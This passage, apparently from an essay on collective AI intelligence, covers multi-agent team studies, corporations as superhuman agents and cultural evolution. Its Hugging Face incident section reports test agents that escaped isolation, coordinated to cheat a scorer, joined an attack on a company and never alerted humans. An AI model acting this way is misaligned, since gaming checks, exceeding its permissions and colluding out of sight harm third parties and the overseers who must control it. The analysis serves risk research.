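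The main argument for worrying about fleets anyway is that training shapes every copy at once. If training gave a model a goal about the world that outweighed its instructions, every instance would have that goal, including those working for opposed customers, and they could act together after very little communication. They could have such a goal even if they followed instructions on ordinary days. But they would still have to find out when and where to act, and each instance starts out knowing only its own context.

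Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of having many of them. Suppose n copies estimate some quantity, their errors are of similar size, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent estimators, and adding more copies can never raise the number above ten. Human experts make correlated errors as well, but they have at least had different teachers and careers.

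### When a team beats a single agent

Communication also uses resources, and researchers have measured how much. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) frames the problem as a choice about how to use a fixed amount of computing. An operator can give it all to one agent, which improves less and less the longer it thinks, or divide it among many agents working in parallel.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in 260 configurations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team that had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In independent teams, the members worked alone and a program joined their answers. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, the members debated with each other. Hybrid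 teams had a coordinator and some direct discussion between members. The table gives each team's change in average score compared with a single agent on five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-based game | −70% | −39% |

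Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because several can search the news and company filings at once. Crafting items in the game is harder to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, and used much of its budget on messages about a job that needed only a few steps. The researchers measured coordination overhead of 58% in independent teams and up to 515% in hybrid ones.

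Mistakes also spread between agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Those figures come from the extra work that coordination failures caused. The difference in final results was smaller, with teams failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, teams will help stronger models less on any given task, although people will also give those models harder tasks. The pattern is fairly loose, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in scores. The researchers also used just 20 problems for each of the two software benchmarks, and newer models have since overtaken all the ones they tested.

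Other comparisons mostly favour the single agent when it gets equal resources. *PACE* (2026) pooled results from several studies, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 360 comparisons, teams scored on average 0.051 lower than a single model that could try several times. Leaving out one especially large study reduced the gap to 0.038. The main exception came when the models had only 100 tokens, or word fragments, to think with. A single agent then ran out of room before it finished reasoning, and teams led by 0.077, but this lead disappeared with 500 tokens. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a planner, an executor and a checker together scored 0.739, the same as one agent, even when the team used two to three times as much computing.

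A well-designed team can still benefit from far more computing than one agent can. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents divided the job of writing provably correct software into subgoals and shared their progress. With GPT-5, giving the same team more calls to the model was better than starting a separate attempt until the team had used about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked through the job in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls.

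These experiments measure efficiency at a fixed budget, which is only part of what matters in a conflict. A side with a million computers can't use them all on one chain of thought, so it may need many agents even if each adds little. It would also face people who respond to what it does, whereas according to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the benchmarks behind the main findings on scaling teams give the agent a task and leave it to act alone.

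### Two million agents on a social network

Much larger groups of agents already exist, though nobody designed them as teams. MoltBook is a social network where over two million AI agents write posts and comments. In *Superminds Test* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues used their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, to post tasks with known answers there. They would count the network as collectively intelligent only if its discussions produced better answers than its best member could alone.

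The hardest tasks were 2,158 expert-level exam questions. No agent commented on 98.4% of them, and a correct answer appeared under only 0.19%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that power the network's agents, got 7.0% and 15.7% right when the researchers asked them directly. Even on the 35 questions that attracted comments, the agents gave four correct answers, while the two models alone gave five and seven.

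Another task needed only school arithmetic, but the researchers scattered the necessary facts over several comments. Ordinary members ignored 93 of the 103 posts. Of the twelve replies that attempted an answer, eleven were right. The simplest task was to continue a count by posting the next number. Thirty-five of the 50 posts got no response, and only six of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

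The exam comparison is rather unfair to the network, because the single models had to answer while its members could scroll past the questions, so we can learn little from it about how well two million agents could reason together if they tried. But it is good evidence that large numbers and a place to talk aren't enough. Most of the agents seem to have lacked a reason to join in, since the few that tried the arithmetic task did well.

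### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents with a stronger reason to cooperate did so, against their operator's intentions. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from each other, on a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI.

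The group included agents with different weights, and other agents with the same weights were not part of it. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Tens of thousands of other agents in the same tests never joined the message board. Those agents used several models, including these two.

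Each agent's initial goal was to pass its own task. Faults in the test made many of the tasks impossible, so the agents looked for a way to cheat the automatic scorer that would work for all of them. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. The group adopted signals for pausing work, vetoing a plan and claiming ownership. When the owner of one shared file stopped answering, a teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and took over. Agents often understood messages that seem too short for a stranger to follow, perhaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks.

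At other times they coordinated badly. They duplicated each other's work, ignored requests to wait and overwrote shared files. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

The agents' goals seem to have been partly shared and partly indexical, meaning that each agent also cared about its own task in particular. Some agents ran experiments that would help the others but would probably ruin their own task, much as a single agent might sacrifice a part of itself. But recruiters looked for volunteers that had little time left, and often ones that believed they had already spoiled their own result. One volunteer wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that invented one of these experiments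 cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because of the risk to its own task.

They also shared a serious mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Over a thousand agents talked to each other for days without discovering this.

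Most of the roughly 500 agents that used the board without joining the attack were probably absent at the time, not dissenting. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, so at most 53 stayed out. The other non-participants presumably stopped running before the attack or reached the board later. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused completely because it judged the activity malicious. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Objections from within the group occasionally worked. For example, when one agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher, the agent that had proposed it complied. Still, the 500 non-participants give little reason to expect that dissenting copies will restrain or report the rest.

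In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) places the group between a crowd and a corporation. The group outlasted individual members, gave them different roles, and produced rules that they treated as reasons to act. One wrote, "We should obey collective." But the group had no fixed membership and no single procedure for deciding. Grinbaum also warns that press reports of a "swarm" or a "hive mind" turned thousands of small interactions into a story with one main character. The investigators may have made a similar error, because they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and worried that those agents exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

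Grinbaum's position seems about right, and the predictive test of agency helps to show the limits of the group's unity. For a few days, an observer could have predicted a lot by treating the board as one agent that wanted to beat the scorer. When a promising lead appeared on 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Treating the board as one agent would have been much less useful for predicting which agents would sacrifice their own tasks.

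The agents' stated reasons suggest that a common obstacle united them more than loyalty did. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. If they had learned that the scorer didn't check how they got their answers, most would probably have submitted them and left.

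## Are corporations and states already superhuman agents?

Companies design jet engines and states have put people on the Moon, which no individual could do alone. If these organisations count as superhuman agents, then people have lived alongside such agents for centuries and have mostly managed to restrain them. That history would be reassuring about AI only if organisations are superhuman in the same ways an AI system might be.

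### What each extra person adds

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several ways a group can outdo an individual. Its members can work in parallel, teach each other what they learn, specialise, catch each other's mistakes and average out their errors.

Working side by side only speeds up the parts of a job that people can divide. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about machines with many processors in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. Suppose n workers can share a fraction p of a job, while the rest has to happen one step after another. Together they are faster than one worker by a factor of

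$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

If one person would need twenty years to do a job, and a team could share 95% of the work, a hundred people would need about 14 months and a thousand would need just over a year. The other 5% takes a year however many people there are, so a team can never be more than 20 times as fast as one person. Real groups are slower, because this calculation leaves out the time they spend talking to each other.

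A faster mind doesn't have this problem, because it speeds up every step. Someone who thought and worked a hundred times faster would finish the same job alone in about ten weeks, as long as no step had to wait for the outside world.

Some jobs hardly divide at all, such as thinking of a good plan. A group can still ask everyone for a plan and adopt the best one. If the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the best of N independent ideas is

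$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N \le \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. The middle column of the table gives m_N, the number of standard deviations by which the best idea exceeds the average one.

| People proposing ideas | Best idea | Idea chosen by an unreliable group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
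| 8 billion | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The middle column is for a group that can always recognise its best idea. The last column is for a group whose ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with the ideas' true quality, which halves the gain. A million people with this weaker judgement end up with a slightly worse idea than a hundred people who can always spot the best one. Both columns apply only if people think independently. If any two people's ideas have a correlation of 0.5, the best of a million is only about 3.4 standard deviations above average, even with perfect judgement.

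How easily a group can recognise a good idea depends on the problem. Checking a mathematical proof or running a program's tests is usually far easier than writing the proof or the program, but a bold strategy may look like a foolish one until somebody tries it. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. A committee of those experts would probably have rejected the move if one of them had suggested it.

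### Experiments on small groups

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave puzzles to people working alone and to groups of four. On the first three puzzles, individuals succeeded in 5 of 63 attempts and groups in 8 of 15. A group of four is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the puzzle. With that advantage alone, the groups would have solved about four of the 15, so discussion may have helped too. As AI Impacts notes, Shaw also found that most of the suggestions groups rejected were wrong, and that most were rejected by someone other than the person who made them. But she had only five groups on these puzzles, and she compared them with typical individuals, not the best person available.

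Later experiments mostly favoured groups too, with some exceptions. AI Impacts describes a 1938 study by Thorndike in which groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Solvers can check each other's answers against the clues, whereas a crossword's designer has to make many choices fit together. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than groups of two. Larger groups did do better in a 1924 study by Gordon, who averaged people's estimates of an object's weight so that random errors cancelled out.

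Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) asked whether some groups are generally more intelligent than others. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and bargaining. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence and with that of the cleverest member. It correlated more strongly with how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the talking.

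Other psychologists dispute this. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between their groups, and Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups and again found a general factor, which depended more on how the groups worked together than on individual skill. Even if this factor exists, it would not show that groups are superhuman, because it ranks small groups against each other and does not measure how far the best of them exceeds a very able person. Few of these groups had more than an hour or two to learn to work together.

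### Chess and aircraft

Chess players have twice tested a large group against the best individual of the day. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had a day for each move, and the crowd chose its moves by vote, with advice from four young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game, so the crowd played far better than its average member would have.

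Magnus Carlsen's 2025 game against the World ended in a draw after 32 moves and 46 days (Morse, *Magnus Carlsen held to draw by 143,000 opponents*, 2025). The players again had 24 hours per move, and five coaches advised the World. Carlsen said the World had played very soundly, though perhaps not very enterprisingly. The 508,000 votes cast average to only about 16,000 per move, so most of the 143,000 people who had signed up didn't vote on a typical move. The draw is also a little hard to interpret, because any phone could by then run a chess program much stronger than Carlsen, and some voters may have cheated by using one.

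Two games are a very small sample, but they fit the best-of-N model fairly well. The World's strongest players could suggest good moves, but other people had to recognise them without any tests to run. Voting on each move separately also makes it hard to follow a plan. One majority may choose the first step of an attack and a different majority may choose to defend on the next move, much as the political party in List and Pettit's example voted for policies that didn't fit together.

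Nobody at Boeing could alone design an airliner nearly as good as one the whole company can produce. One team can design the wings while another works on the landing gear, as long as they agree on how the parts will join. Each team can include people who have spent their careers on one component, and tests reveal many of their mistakes before anybody flies. The airliner depends on more knowledge than one person could hold, even though somebody knows each piece of it.

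A company's strategy seems closer to chess. A firm that needs to win a price war can hire a brilliant chief executive, but it can't reliably combine a thousand decent strategists to produce a better strategy than any one person could. A commenter on AI Impacts' article about group intelligence wrote that a strong chess program makes no mistakes that an ordinary player could recognise. Companies do make mistakes that outsiders can recognise. For example, share prices often rise when a company finally dismisses a chief executive whom outsiders had long thought a failure.

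AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, compares companies with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence and finds that they come closest to the collective form. They lack superhuman speed, because no number of people could program an operating system in a minute. They also lack superhuman quality. For example, ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity in Einstein's place.

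One reader objected that clever enough organisation might let ordinary people reproduce the thinking of a greater mind, and in principle it could. A large crowd with pencils could do the arithmetic of a modern chess program and produce better moves than any member could find or explain. But somebody would first have to write the program, and the crowd would be extremely slow. Existing companies are superhuman mainly in the breadth of their knowledge and the amount of work they can do.

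### The argument from corporations

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that people who worry about a robot takeover have overlooked the artificial agents they already live with. Like List, he treats a corporation as an agent in its own right. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in its employees' minds and skills. It can outlive all of them and act against even the most powerful, as Apple did when it forced out its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. Kuipers puts non-profits, unions, churches and governments in the same category.

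Kuipers thinks that competition gives companies a drive to survive, because those that fail to protect their wealth tend to disappear. A robot has such a drive only if its design includes one. He also thinks that companies can influence the laws meant to restrain them, and that the largest negotiate with most states as equals. In his pessimistic scenario, humans survive, but corporations control them much as farmers control dairy cows. He thinks this is avoidable, partly because the law lets directors consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests.

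Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses the comparison to attack the argument for AI catastrophe. The argument is roughly that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad for humans, and that systems with such goals will probably take control of the future. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want, and they can do far more than any individual can. By the same reasoning, they should have destroyed or enslaved everyone, but people generally regard them as a manageable problem. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly argued that competition and law, which already restrain powerful organisations, could restrain AI systems too.

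Corporations have done serious harm. Cigarette companies, for example, spent decades hiding what they knew about the dangers of smoking, and tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, according to the World Health Organization. But these companies didn't wipe out their customers or take over the governments that eventually taxed and regulated them.

Grace expects the reply that companies' human members restrain them, or that companies aren't clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that the argument for AI catastrophe then has to include those conditions. This seems right. An argument that mentions only great ability and imperfect goals would also predict catastrophe from companies, so anyone who fears AI more than companies has to say which differences matter and show that AI systems will have them.

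### How an AI system could differ from a company

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, includes speed in his list of such differences. A company can't react faster than the people in it, and usually reacts much more slowly, which gives courts and regulators time to catch up. An AI system could do large amounts of work and still react quickly. This difference already exists for thinking and for anything that happens inside computers, but much less for physical work.

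Yudkowsky also points to self-improvement. A company can change its rules and train its staff, but it can't redesign their brains. Attempts to make an organisation cleverer often just add paperwork. An AI system might improve the software that does its thinking, then use the better software to make further improvements. Companies have nevertheless improved greatly over the centuries through inventions such as double-entry bookkeeping and the assembly line. The difference would therefore be one of pace, and its size depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

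His third difference is internal unity. Employees want many things besides their company's success, and an executive may refuse to break the law for the company for fear of going to prison. Copies of an AI system might all work for one goal and have no separate lives to protect. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were far from that unified, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Someone planning a comparable crime with 700 employees would have to expect several of them to reveal it.

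A company's human members also limit how far its goals can drift from the public interest, because they have a stake in human survival. The goals can still drift a long way, but nobody at a tobacco company wants human extinction, which would kill them and their families. The company also needs living customers and workers. This limit is probably the most important difference between a company and an AI system, because it would hold even for a company much faster and cleverer than today's. An AI system would lack it if the system could run its own power stations and factories, or if it didn't care about its own survival.

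Finally, companies have rivals of equal size. Any company faces competitors, suppliers, governments and a suspicious public, all made up of people about as clever as its own staff. An AI system far ahead of everyone else would have no such rivals, but this difference depends on its lead. If several developers had AI systems of similar ability, each system would have rivals too, although the systems might work together instead of restraining each other.

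Grace's comparison is therefore quite good evidence about AI systems that are slow to act, depend on people and have rivals, but weak evidence about a system that acts fast, doesn't depend on people and has no rivals, because no company has ever had those features.

### The worse record of states

Governments may also be a better comparison than companies. Those of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and somebody worried about the most capable AI systems should compare those systems with the most capable human organisations.

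States have a much worse record. Mao Zedong's government caused a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed tens of millions of people. Several governments have built nuclear arsenals that could kill far more, and have come close to using them by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. For a few minutes, the state's safety had depended on the judgement of one person inside it, who had good reasons of his own not to want a nuclear war.

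People have survived all this, but survival is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Two or more states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe had been 1% in every year since then, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would have been about 46%. So it is hardly surprising that no catastrophe has happened, even if the danger was considerable all along.

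Another reason companies have a better record is that states restrain them. Governments don't let companies keep nuclear weapons or large armies, and a company that came to rival its government probably wouldn't do so for long. The English East India Company did have a large army and ended up ruling much of India. The behaviour of companies without armies is therefore weak evidence of what an equally selfish organisation would do if nothing above it could stop it.

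No government has ever ruled everyone, and the most oppressive have eventually fallen or softened, so the history of states doesn't show that a superhuman agent always ends up in control either. These governments faced rival states, their rulers died, and they needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. As with companies, the restraints came largely from their human members and from rivals of similar strength. A state whose soldiers and officials were AI systems might lose the restraint that human members provide, even if a human still gave the orders.

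### AI systems against human teams in 2026

Companies are best at large jobs that people can divide and check. By 2026, AI systems had begun to do some of these much faster than human teams. For example, Jarred Sumner wanted to move Bun, the toolkit he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how instances of Anthropic's model Claude converted all 535,496 lines of code in eleven days.

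Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then mostly monitored the output and changed the procedure when it went wrong. At the peak, about 64 instances worked at once. After one instance translated a file, two others looked for faults, seeing only the result and not the reasoning behind it. Two minutes into the first full run, the instances began to interfere with each other. One set aside uncommitted changes in their shared files, and another discarded them. Sumner banned the commands responsible and restarted the work.

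He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. By that estimate, the instances were roughly 33 times faster, and their work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The new version passed Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. Sumner has since found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced, many in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was apparently running on millions of devices.

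This is strong evidence that AI systems can do such work, but weaker evidence of how much faster they do it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and his figure of three engineers for a year is a guess. Anthropic also claims that its developers moved ten other software packages, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines of code, to new programming languages in one month.

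The job was also close to ideal for a large team. Each file could go to a different instance, the old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and the tests showed when it failed to. Even so, The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took only about two days. None of the code compiled at that point, and the instances needed about twelve more hours to fix about 1,600 errors. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to run and pass its tests on every platform, and making it easier to maintain. Amdahl's law predicts something like this, since the parts of a job that are hard to divide take up a larger share of the total time as the rest gets faster.

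AI systems have done much worse when nobody could tell them exactly what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model usually handles. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments to answer each question. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would have graded NeurIPS submissions.

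They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering without help, including surveying the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no good method existed.

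Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. It looks as if the agents could recognise a bad paper but didn't act on that judgement, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers might have rejected a good paper too.

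They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, to check that their set-up hadn't caused the poor results. This agent improved on the earlier ones by using real data, but it spent nearly all its budget in just over two days and again produced no new contribution. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' instructions and tools. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems. This is a small piece of evidence against rapid self-improvement, though it concerns the software around a model and not the model itself.

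Two papers are too few to establish much, and the reviewers, who had already answered the research questions themselves, knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are publicly sceptical of runaway AI progress and acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the experiment. The researchers also couldn't test Fable 5 on the questions, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. But their method avoids a problem with the AI-written papers that have passed anonymous peer review, which is that the AI's developers could submit many papers and report only those accepted.

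A company also needs people who can tell that a project is failing and think of something better to try, and it may have far fewer of them than people who carry out the work. If the pattern in these two cases is general, AI systems of this kind could replace many of a company's engineers but still depend on its best researchers to choose the direction. The systems would then have less power on their own than they would add to organisations that have such researchers.

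## Does an AI system's power come from its own ability or from the society it works in?

A Boeing engineer left alone in a field might manage to build a glider, but not an airliner. People disagree over whether a very capable AI system would depend on society in the same way. In a conflict, people might be able to take away the system's power if it came mostly from knowledge, equipment and permissions they supply, but not if it came mostly from the system's own ability.

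### A larger slice of the same stock

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks that human power comes mostly from society. She compares Alice, a genius born in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary present-day American. Fetching water could take up Alice's whole day, whereas Bob can order drinks from other continents. Much of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and the many people after her, who shared and saved their discoveries. Bob also benefits from better coordination through banks and the internet, whereas Alice can at best attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

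Within a single society, intelligence doesn't seem to bring people great power. Today's geniuses live much like their neighbours, with the same phones, hospitals and aircraft. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Earnings are a crude measure of power, but this difference is too small to suggest that clever people are taking over.

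In Grace's view, a cleverer individual gets more of the technology society already has, but not better technology. Someone twice as able as everyone else may earn twice as much, but can't buy a phone that is twice as good, because nobody has made one. One person also can't improve society's technology much. In a country of 100 million equally productive workers, one who became twice as productive would raise total output by one part in 100 million. Even a worker who could do the work of a million others would raise it by only about 1%.

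So only something on the scale of a society should produce achievements on that scale. Grace thinks the Manhattan Project might have needed twice as many person-years without certain people, though she suspects they were mostly managers. An AI system somewhat cleverer than John von Neumann would have helped the project a great deal, but the project would still have needed its factories and other workers.

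Grace also doubts that such a system would build up private technology. Households don't do this, because selling their labour and buying what others make works far better. A moderately superhuman AI system would probably sell its work too. Its discoveries would then become part of the technology that everybody uses, and the payment would go to its owner.

All this assumes that many ordinary workers can replace one exceptional one, but Grace notes an exception. If the best mathematicians can only solve problems up to level nine on some scale of difficulty, humanity as a whole can't solve a level-ten problem either. The first machine to solve one would overtake the best human and the whole species at once. Her argument is therefore strongest for projects that need a lot of labour, like building bombs or aircraft, and weakest for single ideas that nobody has been able to think of.

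### The collective brain

Research on cultural evolution mostly supports Grace's account of the past. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna describe a society as a "collective brain". Its members copy, combine and slightly improve each other's ideas, so technology can become more complex than any one of them could design alone. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that nobody alive could recreate their own world in a single lifetime.

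Henrich (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded at Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior in 1861. They couldn't fish or hunt well enough to feed themselves, and lived on fish from local people and on nardoo, a fern that the locals knew how to prepare. Both men died in a place where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They had ordinary human brains but lacked the knowledge needed to survive there.

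Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, describe a laboratory experiment in which people learned to tie climbing knots from the previous group of participants and then taught the next. Some had several teachers and others had fewer. In the final generation, the worst performer with more teachers did better than the best performer with fewer. Similarly, the number of patents per person in American counties doubled in the two decades after the railway arrived. This could partly be because railways also brought money and customers, but Henrich and Muthukrishna also cite studies of immigration that used more or less accidental differences between counties.

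A larger population does not always give a society better technology. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), studies of Polynesia and Oceania link larger island populations to more developed traditional tools. But *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects population size as the explanation for changes in prehistory. Tasmania is a standard example of a small, isolated society that lost technology, but its people lost simple bone tools while they continued to make stone tools, clothes and canoes. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population matters much less in the theoretical models under a different definition of complexity.

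*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which having more teachers even made things worse. Participants' paper planes flew further with each generation when they learned from one earlier participant's plane, but there was no progress when they could learn from two or four, possibly because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind at once. These disputes hardly affect Grace's argument, because they are about how many people it takes to accumulate knowledge, and Vaesen and the other critics don't claim that people could manage without accumulated knowledge.

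A more serious difficulty for Grace is that ability and shared knowledge may multiply each other. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna advises that for innovators "it's better to be social rather than smart". Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested the effects of both ability and shared knowledge. Students played a 45-minute computer game in which they combined simple resources into tools, used the tools to cut logs, and built totem poles from the logs. Some played alone, while others played in groups of six and could see what their group members had invented and how to make it. Derex and Boyd also ran bots, simple programs that tried combinations at random.

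| Average score | Alone | In a group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

Sharing knowledge doubled the bots' scores but multiplied the people's by eight. People playing alone also beat the bots that shared what they learned. So a better thinker may get much more out of the same society, and a machine that reasoned better than people might benefit from human knowledge more than people do. The size of the effect depends on the game, which gave much higher scores for more complex totems, and random guessing is a very low standard of comparison. The pattern also may not continue above human ability. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that shared knowledge makes individual ability unimportant.

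### What an AI system inherits

An AI system wouldn't start in Alice's position, because training gives it much of what people have written down. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that this makes the success of language models less surprising. People use language to record everything from recipes to scientific findings, so a network that learns to predict text also learns a good deal about the world they describe. Grace accepts that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing this information and at coordinating. If so, they may compete with humans even more strongly than the usual argument about individual intelligence suggests.

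A machine may also be able to avoid a trade-off that people face. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) models a group that must learn M fields of knowledge, where each member has a brain of capacity b. A specialist reaches skill b in one field, while someone who studies everything reaches only b/M in each. Specialists therefore know more about their own fields, but they have less in common and find it harder to work together. In this model, a mind with capacity Mb, or ten times a person's capacity if there are ten fields, could match the specialist in every field without needing specialists to explain their fields to each other.

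An AI system that was expert in many fields could still do only a limited amount of work in a day, just as a doctor who knew all of medicine couldn't treat everyone in New York. But on a problem that depends on connecting several fields, the system could have the benefit of a varied team without needing to coordinate several people.

Adding to society's knowledge may be harder for an AI system than inheriting it. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes experiments with populations of AI agents in a simulated world. Agents in some populations created institutions and norms and kept building on each other's work, but only when environmental pressure, limits on the agents' thinking and lasting shared objects reinforced each other. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped developing. An AI system that broke away from human society would have to keep knowledge growing without human researchers, and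 many clever agents might not be enough to do that.

### What text leaves out

People know how to do many things that they have never managed to write down. Henrich and Muthukrishna call this tacit knowledge and note that people learn it through apprenticeship and practice. They cite research by César Hidalgo, Ricardo Hausmann and others, who found that countries can't innovate in an industry unless they already have related ones. Countries without related industries may fail because they lack workers with the right experience, although they will also lack suppliers and machinery.

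Derex and Boyd's game roughly shows how much it helps to see how others make things. In some groups, members could see each other's inventions but not the combinations that produced them. These groups scored 654 on average, less than half as much as groups with full information, and none of their members beat the best person playing alone.

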